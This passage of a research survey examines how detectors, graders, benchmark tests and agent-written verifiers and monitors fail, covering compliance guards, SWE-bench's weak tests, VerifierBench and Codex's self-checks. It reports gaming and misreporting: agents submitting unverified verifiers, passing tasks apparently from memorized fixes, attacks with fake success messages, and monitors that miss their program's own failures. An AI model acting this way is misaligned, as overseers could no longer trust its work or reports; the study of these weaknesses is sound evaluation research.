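Deleting, shuffling or swapping the rule caused no significant drop in any of the 20 fields. Deleting the scenario caused a significant drop in 19, which shows that the experiment could detect one. The results were the same on two larger Llama models. On two Qwen models, deleting the rule caused small but significant drops in two of the 20 fields.

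The benchmark is partly responsible for this result. Its scenarios seem to give away the answer, which would let a detector do well without the rule. The experiment then couldn't show whether the detector would use the rule when it had to. A probe that the group had fitted only to positive and negative film reviews averaged 0.914 on these cases, apparently because violations in the benchmark sound bad in much the same way as poor reviews do.

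The group therefore needed cases in which the rule decides the verdict. They first wrote 208 pairs. Each pair put the same scenario under a permissive rule, which made it compliant, and a prohibitive rule, which made it a violation. Their original probe scored 0.502, no better than chance. Probes they trained on these pairs did much better, reaching 0.887 on the smallest model. But the verdict always matched the kind of rule, so the trained probes could have learned to tell the two kinds apart and ignored the scenario.

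### Two rules crossed with two scenarios

Sadhu and colleagues varied the rule and the scenario together. In one example, a bank may use simplified customer checks for a dormant account if its balance is low enough. The example has two accounts, each holding $2,500.

| | Retail account | Institutional account |
|---|---|---|
| Rule A: limit of $1,000 for retail accounts and $5,000 for institutional ones | violation | compliant |
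| Rule B: the same two limits, swapped | compliant | violation |

Each rule appears once with each verdict, and so does each scenario, so neither predicts the answer on its own. A check that scores the rule and the scenario separately and adds the two scores can't get all four cells right either. The retail account would need the higher violation score under rule A, but the institutional account would need it under rule B. Adding a score for the rule raises or lowers both accounts' scores equally, so it can't reverse their order. The check has to find the type of account in the scenario, look up the limit for that type in the rule, and compare that limit with the balance.

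The group wrote 200 such sets of four across eight fields, with verdicts that follow mechanically from the numbers. Tossing a coin for each cell would get all four right in 6.25% of sets.

| Detector | AUROC | Sets with all four right |
|---|---|---|
| Bag of words | 0.500 | 0% |
| Original probe, on three models | 0.50–0.54 | 0–3.5% |
| Best probe trained on the crossed cases | 0.670 | 11.0% |
| Llama Guard 3 and Qwen3Guard | 0.50–0.52 | 0–0.5% |
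| Latent Policy Guard | 0.535 | 1.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, immediate verdict | 0.507 | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, step-by-step reasoning | 0.849 | 74.4% |

Several detectors score below 6.25% because they tend to give near-identical texts the same verdict, which is also why others fell below chance on PrimeVul's pairs. Llama Guard 3 and Qwen3Guard could not have done well, because they judge texts against fixed lists of harms and never receive the rule. Their scores show that they are unsuited to this task but are not evidence that they misread rules.

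Training on the crossed cases helped the probe only a little. The best result, 11.0% on the model Qwen3-8B, has a 95% confidence interval of 7.4% to 16.1%, so it is probably better than coin tosses but far too low to be useful. On the smallest model, the type of trained probe that had scored 0.887 on the earlier pairs scored 0.501 on the crossed cases. This is good evidence that it had learned to recognise permissive rules rather than to apply them.

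The last two rows come from one model, Llama 3.1 8B, with the same rules and scenarios. It performed at chance when it had to answer at once, but got about three-quarters of the sets completely right when it could write out its reasoning first. This shows that a small general model can solve most of these cases. However, the group ran the reasoning version on only 40 sets, with a confidence interval of 59% to 85%, and it used far more computation than an immediate verdict. Reasoning step by step was enough to avoid the failure in most of these sets, but it may not be necessary, because Llama 3.1 8B is a small, old model and a stronger one might apply the rule correctly without writing anything down.

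### A guard that cites the right clause

Latent Policy Guard is a more informative case than the other guards because its makers designed it to read whatever policies a customer supplies and name the one that a text violates. Sadhu and colleagues gave it 200 violations from the crossed cases, each with a list containing the broken rule and four irrelevant ones. The guard flagged 182. They then changed the lists but not the scenarios.

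| Change to the list | Should the verdict change? | How often it changed |
|---|---|---|
| Replace the broken rule with its permissive counterpart | Yes | 7.1% |
| Remove the broken rule | Yes | 44.5% |
| Put the same rules in a different order | No | 7.5% |
| Add more irrelevant rules | No | 2.7% |

Substituting the permissive counterpart, the other rule from the same set of four, should have cleared every case because it allows what the scenario describes. But it changed the verdict only about as often as reordering the list did, so the guard hardly responds to the limits that a rule sets. Removing the rule had a larger effect, which shows that the guard does respond to whether a relevant rule is present.

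When the broken rule was on the list, the guard cited its position correctly 91% to 95% of the time. The guard can find the rule on dormant accounts just by matching the topic, but the verdict requires comparing numbers. An auditor who looked only at the citations would wrongly conclude that the guard was applying the rules. On the what-if view of understanding, the guard is like the boy who can repeat that faulty wiring caused the fire.

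### A bag of words on seven compliance benchmarks

If detectors can ignore the rule, published scores on compliance benchmarks may not measure how well detectors apply it. Sadhu and colleagues ran bag-of-words classifiers on seven public benchmarks to see how well they could score using vocabulary alone.

| Benchmark | AUROC of bag of words | AUROC of probe | Can the benchmark test a detector's use of rules? |
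|---|---|---|---|
| DynaBench | 0.982 | 0.784 | No |
| AIReg-Bench | 0.957 | 0.943 | No |
| SafePyramid | over 0.90 | 0.871 | No |
| OmniCompliance | 0.896 | 0.952 | No |
| CompliBench | 0.879 | 0.700 | Borderline |
| FlexBench | 0.802 | 0.832 | Yes |
| IFEval | 0.574 | 0.628 | Yes |

The probe looks better than word counts on OmniCompliance, the 20-field benchmark from the deletion experiment, but it did not meet the stricter standard the group had set in advance. That standard required it to beat the best of several simple methods, including the one based on film reviews, in at least 12 fields, and the probe did so in 11.

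The shortcuts take different forms. In SafePyramid, the text of the rule predicts the verdict but the conversation doesn't, so a classifier can score over 0.90 from the rule alone. In AIReg-Bench, human experts supplied the labels, but the style of the documents still predicts them. DynaBench's 0.982 comes from training and testing within its test set. A bag-of-words classifier trained on the official training data did little better than chance on the same test cases, so the high score reflects a pattern in the test set that a developer following the normal procedure wouldn't have found.

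IFEval has the weakest shortcut because its labels come from a program that checks whether a response follows formatting instructions, so nobody wrote a story to match a label. The probe has little advantage there either, and it did not beat simple counts of formatting features in any of the benchmark's seven categories.

### Rewrites that keep the meaning by construction

The right verdicts for the crossed cases follow from arithmetic. Testers who reword ordinary sentences are less certain of the right verdict, which is one reason only 62% of the failures that Terragni's group reviewed were genuine. *LGMT* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an example. The sentence "My car has four wheels" implies that the speaker owns a car. If a tester replaces "car" with the near-synonym "vehicle", the sentence no longer implies this, and a model is right to change its answer.

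Zhou and colleagues avoid this by translating sentences into logical formulas and changing only the formulas. For example, "All birds can fly" is logically equivalent to "Anything that cannot fly is not a bird". Translating the formulas back into English can still introduce mistakes, so they checked a sample of the results.

In *Where the Verifier Fails*, Xin (2026) tested four maths graders, which are verifiers that decide whether a model's answer matches a reference answer. Developers use them to score benchmarks and to reward models during training. Xin applied 43 kinds of edit to 4,990 reference answers in mathematical notation. Most kept the answer's value, and the others made it wrong. The graders returned 307,420 verdicts. Rejecting a rewrite that must equal the reference answer is a false rejection, and no human judge has to confirm it.

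Two examples start from the reference answer `\frac{1}{2}`, which is LaTeX for one half:

- `\frac{1}{2}.` adds a full stop. Math-Verify, a widely used grading library, rejected it in both of the settings that Xin tested.
- `\dfrac{1}{2}` prints the same fraction in a larger size. Math-Verify rejected it in the setting for plain expressions.

The graders accepted 53.8% to 95.2% of equivalent rewrites of their reference answers. The last column lists the forms that caused the most failures.

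| Grader | Equivalent rewrites accepted | Main sources of failure |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Math's text normaliser | 95.2% | Spaces and punctuation (50%), fractions and decimals (32%) |
| Three-stage grader using SymPy | 87.3% | Unreduced fractions (52%), spaces and punctuation (17.5%) |
| Math-Verify, LaTeX setting | 79.9% | Spaces and punctuation (93%), sets (4%) |
| Math-Verify, plain setting | 53.8% | Spaces and punctuation (74%), LaTeX maths markers (23%) |

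An earlier report found that one grader accepted about 94% of its own reference answers, and attributed the failures to the difficulty of parsing LaTeX. Xin's breakdown suggests that much of the trouble has a simpler cause, such as stray spaces and final full stops. A few lines of code to strip these would probably remove most of the failures in Math-Verify's LaTeX setting.

The ranking depends on which forms each grader is expected to handle. Xin scored each grader only on the forms that Xin judged it should handle, and so did not penalise DeepSeek-Math's normaliser for rejecting all 2,696 rewrites that involved sets or unreduced fractions. The published figures imply that if every grader were scored on every form, the normaliser's acceptance rate would be about 87%, level with the SymPy grader, and that of Math-Verify's plain setting would be about 42%.

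The SymPy grader never rejected an equivalent answer. When it failed on one, it had crashed or otherwise returned no verdict, which needs a different fix from a wrong rejection. It was also the only grader to accept answers that were off by one. It compares the text first, then the numbers, then the algebra, and the numerical comparison allows a relative difference of 0.0001. For a reference answer of 1,000, the answer 1,001 differs by 0.001 and fails, but for 10,000, the answer 10,001 differs by exactly 0.0001 and passes. The grader rejected all 1,081 off-by-one answers with references below 10,000 and accepted all 206 with references of 10,000 or more, a threshold that the overall false acceptance rate of 16% does not show.

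### Strings on either side of a rule's border

Testers can take the idea further with formal languages, because the rules are exact and testers can produce as many edited cases as they like. A formal language is a set of strings of symbols that follow some rule, such as "contains `aa` somewhere" or "has an even number of `a`s". In *MLRegTest*, a benchmark of 1,800 such languages, van der Poel, Lambert and colleagues (2023) trained four kinds of small neural network to tell strings that follow a rule from strings that break it.

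They tested the networks on random strings and on *border pairs*. In a border pair, one string follows the rule and the other breaks it, but inserting, deleting or replacing a single symbol turns one into the other. For the rule "contains `aa` somewhere", `cbaad` and `cbad` would be a border pair, though the test strings are longer. The table gives the average accuracy. Half of the strings in every test set follow the rule, so guessing would score 50%.

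| Length of strings | Random strings | Border pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 20 to 29 symbols, as in training | 94.4% | 78.1% |
| 31 to 50 symbols | 88.8% | 73.4% |

Switching from random strings to border pairs lowered scores by about 16 points, roughly three times as much as switching from short strings to long ones. A wrong rule can easily do well on random strings. Some of the languages use an alphabet of 64 symbols, so any one letter is rare in a random string. Suppose a network should accept only strings that contain `aa`, but it learned to accept every string with at least two `a`s, wherever they are. It would still be right on about 97% of the short random strings, because it accepts every string that contains `aa`, and most random strings without `aa` have at most one `a`. But it would wrongly accept a border string in which another letter separates the two `a`s.

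Jeffrey Heinz, one of the benchmark's creators, says the networks "weren't learning the same thing as the underlying pattern" (*How Much Does AI Really Understand*, Stony Brook University, 2026). Unlike in some other detection tasks, the labels here are beyond dispute and each string contains everything needed to classify it, so a network that had learned the rule would score 100% on all four test sets.

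Some networks came close to that. The gated recurrent unit (GRU), one of the four types, averaged 84.5% on short border pairs, compared with 71.4% to 75.8% for the other three. After training on only 1,000 strings from a language that requires an even number of `a`s, a GRU got 99.96% of the long border strings right. On the same task, a transformer, the design behind today's language models, reached 81%, and the other two types scored at chance. All these networks are tiny, with at most about 1.1 million parameters, so the rankings are weak evidence about large language models.

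### Edits that nobody thought of

Gardner and colleagues write that contrast sets have only "negative predictive power", meaning they can reveal a fault but can't rule one out, because nobody can write out every possible edit to a case. As with other designed tests, the people who choose the edits may overlook the same things as the people who built the check.

Even careful test suites have such gaps. Luz de Araujo and Roth (2023), in *Cross-functional Analysis of Generalisation in Behavioural Learning*, report that CheckList's sentiment tests swap the names of people but not those of organisations, so a model could react to company names and still pass. They trained models on some kinds of test from such suites and evaluated them on the others. The models improved greatly on the kinds they were trained on, but sometimes got worse on the others and on ordinary data. Adding ordinary data to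 the training data reduced these losses. Risse and Böhme (2023), in *Uncovering the Limits of Machine Learning for Automatic Vulnerability Detection*, found a similar pattern in code, where training detectors on one harmless rewrite didn't protect them against others.

A check may also handle each of two edits separately but fail when they occur together, so a suite that makes only one edit at a time will miss the fault. With 20 possible edits, there are 190 pairs to test and more than a million combinations in all.

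Finally, these experiments can't measure how often a fault will matter. In the coverage formula, they help estimate how well a check handles a particular form, but not how common that form is. Xin's rewrites show that adding a final full stop can cause a right answer to be marked wrong, but Xin doesn't estimate the effect on any model's benchmark score, because these variations are less common in real answers than in the test.

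## Software tests and verifiers judged by hidden cases

Xin could not estimate how often a model loses a point because of a stray full stop, because the rewritten answers were artificial. Researchers can get closer to a comparable estimate for computer code. Developers of coding agents (language models that open files, edit them and run programs) have submitted thousands of real solutions to public benchmarks, and other researchers have since checked which verdicts were wrong.

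### How SWE-bench accepts a fix

Most of this work concerns SWE-bench, a 2023 benchmark that draws on 12 open-source projects in the programming language Python. Each task starts from an issue, which is a report of a fault or a request for a change, that the project's developers have since resolved. An agent receives the text of the issue and the code from before the fix, and writes a *patch*, a set of edits to the code. The benchmark then runs two groups of tests that the agent hasn't seen:

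- *Fail-to-pass* tests fail on the old code and pass once the developers' own fix is in place.
- *Pass-to-pass* tests pass both before and after that fix, so a failure suggests that the patch has broken something else.

A patch counts as a solution if it passes every test in both groups. According to OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified*, a pass on the first group "means the edit solves the issue". But the developers wrote those tests to accompany their own fix, and had no reason to consider the wrong patches an agent might submit years later, or correct patches that look nothing like theirs.

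Many companies rely on the test results of SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks that OpenAI selected in 2024 after 93 software developers had reviewed 1,699 tasks from the original benchmark. Martinez and Franch (2026), in *What's in a Benchmark?*, counted 133 entries on its leaderboard by September 2025, most of them from industry. *RoboBugBench* (2026) notes that the reviewers flagged 61.1% of the tasks they reviewed for unfair tests, but measured only whether tests would reject a valid patch. Nobody had looked as systematically for tests that would accept a wrong patch.

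### A fix that stops halfway

*Probe to Generate* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) shows how a wrong patch is accepted in task django-11276, which comes from Django, a framework for building websites. Django's `escape()` function converts characters that have a special meaning in web pages into codes. To turn web addresses in a text into links, `urlize()` must first convert the codes back. The issue called for a new format for the codes, so Django's developers edited `escape()` to write the new format and `urlize()` to read it.

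An agent named Trae edited only `escape()`, but `urlize()` still expects the codes that `escape()` used to produce, so a link can come out wrong. The patch passed anyway because the developers' test checks only the output of `escape()`.

| Test | Developers' patch | Trae's patch |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench's test: the output of `escape()` | pass | pass |
| Added test: the final link after `escape()` and `urlize()` | pass | fail |

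Li, Xu and colleagues found the gap without using Trae's patch. They made small changes to the developers' patch, as in mutation testing, and kept every variant that still passed all the tests. One variant they kept had changed the `urlize()` part, so no test depended on that part. The language model GPT-5-mini then wrote a test that the developers' patch passes and the variant fails. Trae's patch also failed this test.

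At least one variant survived in 385 of the 500 tasks, or 77%. Mechanical changes, such as swapping `and` for `or`, produced surviving variants in only 50 tasks, while changes that GPT-5-mini wrote to resemble a developer's plausible mistake produced them in 380. The 77% is the share of tasks in which some wrong patch could pass, not a measure of how many agents had submitted one.

The group read 77 of the affected tasks to see what the tests had missed. In 43 of them, the tests used too few inputs. For example, one fix had to pass on several security settings, but its test used only one value of one setting. In 15 tasks, the tests skipped a path through the code that the fix had also changed. In 13, they checked too little of the result. One fix was meant to make Django return its `Page` objects instead of ordinary lists, but the test turned the result into a list before checking it.

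### How many accepted patches are wrong

In *UTBoost*, Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) made an early attempt to count tasks with insufficient tests. They had the language model GPT-4o write extra tests, ran these on the developers' patches and on the agents' accepted ones, and reviewed by hand the cases where the two behaved differently. They found 36 such tasks in Verified and Lite, a smaller selection of 300 tasks. In one, a function that fits a curve to points had to handle missing values, but the test had values missing from both coordinates. An accepted patch dropped missing values from each coordinate separately, so it stopped with an error when only one coordinate had any.

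The group found 345 wrongly accepted patches, 176 on Lite and 169 on Verified. Weak tests explain only some of them. SWE-bench also uses pattern-matching rules to read test results from a log, and these rules failed when test names appeared in positions its developers hadn't planned for. In one log, they mistook the comment "Regression for #9362" for a test name. On Verified, the extra tests exposed 92 wrong patches and a corrected log reader exposed 79, with a small overlap.

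The corrections changed 18 of 44 rankings on Lite and 11 of 45 on Verified, though often only slightly. The leader on Verified lost seven solutions and the runner-up lost three, leaving them tied at 53.6%.

In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 write tests for untested code near each fix, then write plausible wrong patches and further tests to catch them. They ran the new tests on 11,041 accepted patches from the top 30 agents on Verified. The leading agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, which moved it from first place to fifth, and all 30 agents changed rank. The group also ran the UTBoost tests on the same patches.

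| New tests | Tasks where they reject an accepted patch | Accepted patches rejected | Average fall in score |
|---|---|---|---|
| UTBoost | 10 of 500 | 105 (1.0%) | 0.7 points |
| SWE-ABS | 251 of 500 | 2,184 (19.8%) | 14.6 points |
| SWE-ABS without 53 tasks | 206 of 500 | 1,683 (15.2%) | 11.2 points |

The last row leaves out 53 tasks in which the new tests originally required something specific to the developers' patch. Yu, Cao and colleagues found these by inspecting all 500 tasks, and corrected them before the main count. They report a false-negative rate of 10.6% (53 of 500). *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) points out that this is the share of tasks with a bad new test, not the share of correct patches that the tests reject.

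Even with those tests corrected, some rejections are debatable. One issue asked Django's developers to pass a database password through an environment variable, which can hold only text. The developers' patch converts the password to text. Another 25 patches don't, so they fail if someone has entered the password as a number. The original test tried only a text password. Yu, Cao and colleagues count the 25 as wrong, but the request, as they summarise it, doesn't mention passwords of other types. Two members of the group sorted 100 rejected patches by type of error, classing 47 as faulty logic and 35 as incomplete fixes. That helps show what the tests catch, but it was not a blind judgement of whether each patch was wrong.

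Li, Xu and colleagues found a smaller correction. They added 1,014 tests to 211 tasks, and discarded any test that failed when they rewrote the developers' patch without changing what it does, for instance by renaming variables. The success rates of the top ten agents fell by 4.2% to 9.0%. The studies used different agents and tests, so they don't establish a single true rate of false acceptance. The estimates also depend on what counts as wrong. *RoboBugBench* cites a finding that 29.6% of accepted patches behave differently from the developers' patch. Li, Xu and colleagues cite what appears to be the same figure, but describe it as the share of patches that are incorrect. A patch can behave differently and still be correct if the issue doesn't specify which behavior is required.

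Maintainers can also reject a patch that fixes the issue. METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) reports that maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the test-passing patches written by agents from mid-2024 to late 2025, even after adjusting for noise in the maintainers' decisions. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, asked four maintainers of three SWE-bench projects to review 296 AI-written contributions, according to The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*. Unlike human contributors, the agents could not revise their work after comments. A maintainer's approval also requires more than a working fix, so METR's figure and the 20% from SWE-ABS measure different things.

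### Tests that reject correct work

OpenAI gave up SWE-bench Verified because of the opposite error, false rejection. Its *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a review of 138 tasks that the company's model o3 had not consistently solved in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and OpenAI concluded that at least 59.4% of the tasks had tests that reject correct solutions.

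| Flaw | Share of the 138 tasks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow tests, which demand a particular implementation | 35.5% | The tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that the task never mentions |
| Wide tests, which check behaviour outside the task | 18.8% | The developers fixed three faults at once, and the task describes only one |
| Other problems | 5.1% | |

In the first example, the task was to make a diagram tool read Python's type hints. A patch can do that correctly and still fail, because the test file stops with an error if no function has the expected name.

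The 138 tasks were ones that o3 kept failing, so overly strict tests, which make a task hard to solve, should be more common among them than in the whole set. Still, 59.4% of 138 is 82 tasks, so at least 16% of the whole set has a serious flaw even if the other 362 tasks have none. Epoch AI had earlier put the share of flawed tasks between 5% and 10%, partly because the projects' maintainers had accepted every fix in the set. Their acceptance is a reason to trust the developers' fixes, but it is little evidence of whether the tests would pass other correct fixes.

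Some agents passed these tests anyway. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company had judged almost impossible to solve from the description. In one, the tests required a new parameter, `edit_only`, which the task did not explicitly ask for. In its written reasoning, GPT-5.2 recalled from the release notes that the parameter was in Django 4.1. On a task like this, passing is better evidence that a model has memorized the original fix than that it can repair code.

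OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark of 731 tasks, as a replacement. Later in the year, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of Pro's tasks are broken too. The company withdrew its endorsement, as reported in The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*. A corrected version, SWE-Bench Pro Verified, revises 102 tasks. *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (2026) reports that 75 of those had tests that were too narrow, such as ones requiring an exact wording or order that the task leaves open.

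Strengthening a test suite can make it accept fewer wrong solutions but reject more correct ones, as the 53 tasks in SWE-ABS show. *RoboBugBench*, a benchmark for repairing robot software, therefore measures both errors and publishes both figures or neither. It did worse than SWE-bench on a probe for false acceptance that critics had used on that benchmark.

### VerifierBench

Agents also write their own checks to decide whether their work is finished or which solutions to keep. Yin and colleagues built VerifierBench to measure how well agents write these checks. An agent gets the same instructions and environment as someone solving the task, and writes a program that should accept every right solution and reject every wrong one. It can try the program on solutions it makes up, but it can't see the reference solution or the hidden cases.

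The benchmark has 222 tasks. In 95 of them, a solution is a set of function calls. In 80, it changes the state of a simulated system, such as a bank's records, and in 47 it is a patch from SWE-bench Verified. The 4,993 hidden cases consist of 1,566 correct solutions and 3,427 wrong ones. Most of the correct ones are variants of a reference solution that differ in presentation or reach the goal in a different way. The wrong ones include 798 attacks meant to trick the verifier, for example with a fake success message.

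Yin and colleagues first had to clean up the verifiers that came with the tasks. They removed 45 of the 267 tasks because of confirmed defects. They removed all 37 tasks from one source, Terminal-Bench, 35 of them because the program that read the test results counted skipped tests as passes.

Plain accuracy would be misleading here, because a verifier that rejects everything would be right on 3,427 of the 4,993 cases, or 69%. Yin and colleagues instead use

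score = TPR + TNR − 100

where TPR, the true positive rate, is the percentage of right solutions that a verifier accepts, and TNR, the true negative rate, is the percentage of wrong ones that it rejects, both averaged over the tasks. A verifier that rejects everything has a TPR of 0 and a TNR of 100, so it scores 0 + 100 − 100 = 0. One that accepts everything scores 100 + 0 − 100, also 0, and tossing a coin gives 50 + 50 − 100, which is 0 again. A perfect verifier scores 100, and one that crashes on every case scores −100.

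The group tested 19 models with the same agent software. The table shows the top four and the bottom two.

| Model | Right solutions accepted | Wrong solutions rejected | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-astra | 67.4% | 94.6% | 62.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 67.7% | 86.3% | 54.0 |
| Kimi K3 | 70.2% | 83.2% | 53.4 |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 56.8% | 96.0% | 52.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 31.7% | 82.5% | 14.2 |
| Doubao Seed 2.0 Mini | 21.1% | 89.5% | 10.6 |

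Overall, the verifiers from all 19 models rejected wrong solutions more reliably than they accepted right ones. Depending on the model, they accepted 21.1% to 70.2% of the right solutions and rejected 79.2% to 96.3% of the wrong ones. On function calls, however, eight models' verifiers accepted right solutions more reliably than they rejected wrong ones. On tasks that change a simulated system, the verifiers accepted only 27.7% of the right solutions, averaged across models.

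Most of the false rejections behind the high rejection rates in the table come from verifiers that rejected every case for their task. In records for nine of the models, such verifiers account for 88% to 96% of the false rejections. In one separate run, 75 of the 222 verifiers that GPT-6-astra wrote rejected every case. The published figures imply that the other 147 accepted about 97% of right solutions and rejected about 92% of wrong ones, so they were, if anything, slightly too lenient.

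The same problem makes resistance to attacks a poor measure on its own. On the 47 code tasks, the verifiers written by GPT-5.1 rejected every attack, but they also rejected every correct solution. In all, 17 models wrote verifiers that rejected every attack on those tasks, and their scores ranged from −25.9 to 76.9.

These results depend on the labels being correct. Yin and colleagues ran six checks on the source verifiers, including mutation testing with 1,410 modifications, and every hidden case's label matches the source verifier's verdict. But they acknowledge that the label and the verdict could both be wrong.

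### The banking task

The banking verifier described earlier was among those that rejected every correct solution. In its task, a customer wants to close a credit card, and the agent has to submit a card application and record the customer's reason. The verifier's list of permitted tools left out a harmless one that looks up the customer's past disputes.

GPT-6-astra, running in the agent software Claude Code, had sensibly added the list to catch solutions that tamper with unrelated records. Its own test solution also left out the lookup, but the verifier rejected even this solution for a different reason. The verifier had to replay each solution in the simulated bank, and GPT-6-astra had already used its 20 allowed runs. It admitted in its final message that it had not confirmed the verifier could accept a correct solution, but submitted the verifier anyway.

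On the hidden cases, the verifier labelled the lookup an "unrelated or unsupported mutation" and rejected the correct solutions without replaying any of them. If GPT-6-astra had had a run left, its own test might well have passed, which would have made the verifier seem more reliable even though it would still have rejected correct solutions.

Another of its verifiers failed in almost exactly the same way as the refund rule. In a shop task that involved three office items, the verifier used a list of keywords to identify office items. The list lacked "headphones", so the verifier counted two items instead of three and rejected all nine correct solutions.

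Raising the reasoning setting did not fix this. GPT-6-astra's overall score rose by 0.5 points with one kind of agent software and fell by 1.3 points with another. With the first kind, it ran out of runs on 77 of 127 tasks at the high setting, compared with 4 at the low one. On 30 of the 32 tasks from the source that includes the bank and the shop, it ran out before writing any of the verifier.

### Confirmatory self-testing

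In other cases, the verifier passed all of the agent's tests but was still wrong. The task django-11734 is to fix a bug in Django's database queries. GPT-6-astra wrote a verifier that rejects any patch editing a file named `__init__.py`. Nothing in the task forbids such edits, and all four correct patches in the hidden set include one, so the verifier rejected them all.

GPT-6-astra had written a correct patch and an incorrect one to test this verifier, and it repaired several technical problems until the verifier accepted the first and rejected the second. But the correct patch edited `query.py`, so the ban on `__init__.py` never applied.

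Yin and colleagues call this *confirmatory self-testing*. The agent confirms that its verifier accepts the kind of solution it expected, but doesn't test whether the verifier's other conditions follow from the task. Ten more correct patches to `query.py` would also have passed. In the coverage formula, adding such tests gives a more precise estimate of r, the catch rate on covered patterns, but leaves u unknown.

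More wrong patches would not have helped either. If a wrong patch edits an `__init__.py` file, the verifier rejects it because of the edit rather than the patch's fault. The verdict is still correct, so the ban on such edits appears to work.

To expose the ban, an agent would have to vary something the task allows it to vary, such as which file it puts the fix in. Yin and colleagues suggest tracing each of a verifier's conditions back to the instructions and then testing the condition with such a variation. They have not tested whether this improves verifiers, but there is some evidence that it need not make them too lenient. In three other runs on the same Django task, GPT-6-astra wrote verifiers without the ban, and these accepted all four correct patches and rejected all ten incorrect ones.

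The group traced the faults in 16 verifiers to conditions that the tasks did not justify. For eight verifiers, the agent's tests had passed but used only solutions that the condition allowed. For the other eight, including the bank and shop verifiers, no test with a correct solution had ever passed. The group picked these examples to explain known failures, so the even split doesn't show how common each kind is.

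In *SWEPATCHTEST*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026) found a similar imbalance with many more cases per task. They had agents write test suites for 619 coding tasks and ran them on 82,579 patches, about 45 correct and 89 wrong ones per task. GPT-5.6-sol's suites rejected 88.6% of the wrong patches but accepted only 50.2% of the correct ones. Researchers usually judge such a suite by whether it fails on the faulty code and passes on the developers' fix, and GPT-5.6-sol's suites did this on 59.3% of the tasks. They also gave the right verdict on every patch for only 9.2% of the tasks, and no other agent did better. Some agents showed less imbalance. Claude Opus 4.8's suites accepted 76.5% of the correct patches and rejected 74.1% of the wrong ones.

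In that study, Lu and colleagues counted a patch as correct if it passed the benchmark's official tests, so some of the errors attributed to the agents may be errors in the benchmark. In one task, a web server had to accept several network addresses as its default. The official tests check the order of the addresses, but GPT-5.6-sol's suite did not. Its suite also required an error message when the setting was empty, which the official tests do not require. The issue specifies neither the order nor the error message. Lu and colleagues had removed tasks with poor official tests, but cases like this one remained.

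### Alarms that miss a program's own failures

An agent's verifier usually checks finished work, but Cao, Deng and Kersting (2026), in *Blind to What They Can Fix*, studied checks meant to detect when a working program stops working. They had agents write programs for tasks such as playing an arcade game and improve them over many rounds. The finished program runs without the agent, which is faster and cheaper. They told the agents to include checks on whatever their rules relied on, and a check that keeps failing raises an alarm.

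The group then changed each environment in ways the agents had not seen, but made sure the task could still be done. They counted a program as failing if it kept less than half its original score. The table shows how many failures in programs by Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, raised no alarm under the programs' own checks and under a simple outcome rule, which raises an alarm when the number of successes falls below half the program's usual average.

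| Task | Failures | Missed by the program's own checks | Missed by the outcome rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seaquest (arcade game) | 168 | 52% | 7% |
| Kangaroo (arcade game) | 22 | 55% | 9% |
| Adjusting the capacity of an online service | 25 | 64% | 8% |
| AppWorld (daily report from several apps) | 28 | 89% | not available |
| Craftax (survival game) | 8 | 0% | 25% |

In Seaquest, the player steers a submarine and rescues divers. One of the programs checked that reaching a diver added one to the number on board. The group changed the game so that divers swim away from the submarine. The submarine never reached a diver again, so the check had nothing to test, and no alarm went off as rescues fell to zero. The outcome rule counts rescues, so it catches this at once.

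The comparison somewhat favors the outcome rule. Cao and colleagues define failure as losing more than half of the score, and the rule raises an alarm at nearly the same point. It also uses records of normal runs, which the programs' own checks did not have. It is still fair to criticize the checks for leaving out something so simple. The outcome rule's low miss rate did not come with more false alarms in Seaquest, where it raised an alarm for 11% of the programs that still worked after a change, compared with 23% for the programs' own checks.

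The percentages are uncertain because many failures come from the same few programs and changes. The 95% interval for the programs' own checks runs from 32% to 71% in Seaquest and from 13% to 91% in Kangaroo. In Craftax, the programs' own checks caught all eight failures but also flagged about a third of the programs that still worked.

Most of the missed failures were easy to repair. When the group called Codex again without telling it what had changed, it repaired 69 of 77 in one set of Seaquest runs and all 92 in the online service and AppWorld.

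Codex wrote much better checks after the group added a paragraph to its instructions explaining that a broken check was the only thing that would call the agent back. With new programs, its misses fell from 69% to 6% in Seaquest and from 95% to 0% in AppWorld. In Seaquest, all 16 new programs checked that rescues kept happening within a certain time, which none of the earlier ones had done. Without that check, they would have missed 70%. In AppWorld, a program can't directly check whether its report is correct, so Codex had its programs compare answers from separate sources. This suggests that Codex had been able to write the useful checks but left them out because nobody had made their purpose clear.

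The remedy has limits. Three open models that received the same paragraph in AppWorld still missed 84% to 100% of their failures. When the group told Codex to record every kind of object and the range of every number in Seaquest, the resulting monitors caught every failure but also raised false alarms in 99.8% of normal games.

### A scorer with its rules fixed before the test

Cao and colleagues wrote down in advance a prediction that Codex's misses would persist after the extra paragraph, and they reported that it failed. Roy (2026), in *Beyond Omission*, was similarly disciplined in testing a scorer. Roy studied whether language models leave out more essential information when people ask in Bengali than in English. There were 1,413 answers to score, so Roy used a language model, GPT-5.4, as the judge.

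For each question, the judge received a list of points a good answer must contain. For example, if someone's files suddenly have strange extensions and won't open, the answer must say to disconnect the computer from the network and leave the files alone. The judge also ran safety checks, mostly for claims that contradict the question or established knowledge. Before using the judge, Roy required it to agree with human reviewers to a set standard, including exact agreement on every safety check.

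The first version of the judge agreed on only 25 of 30 safety checks. Roy traced the disagreements to gaps in the instructions, which didn't say, for instance, how serious an error had to be to count. Retesting on the same 30 answers would have shown little, because Roy had rewritten the instructions to resolve those disagreements. Roy finalized the new version before building a fresh set of test answers, including borderline ones meant to be hard to judge under the new rules. A reviewer who had not drafted these answers scored them without knowing which were supposed to be good.

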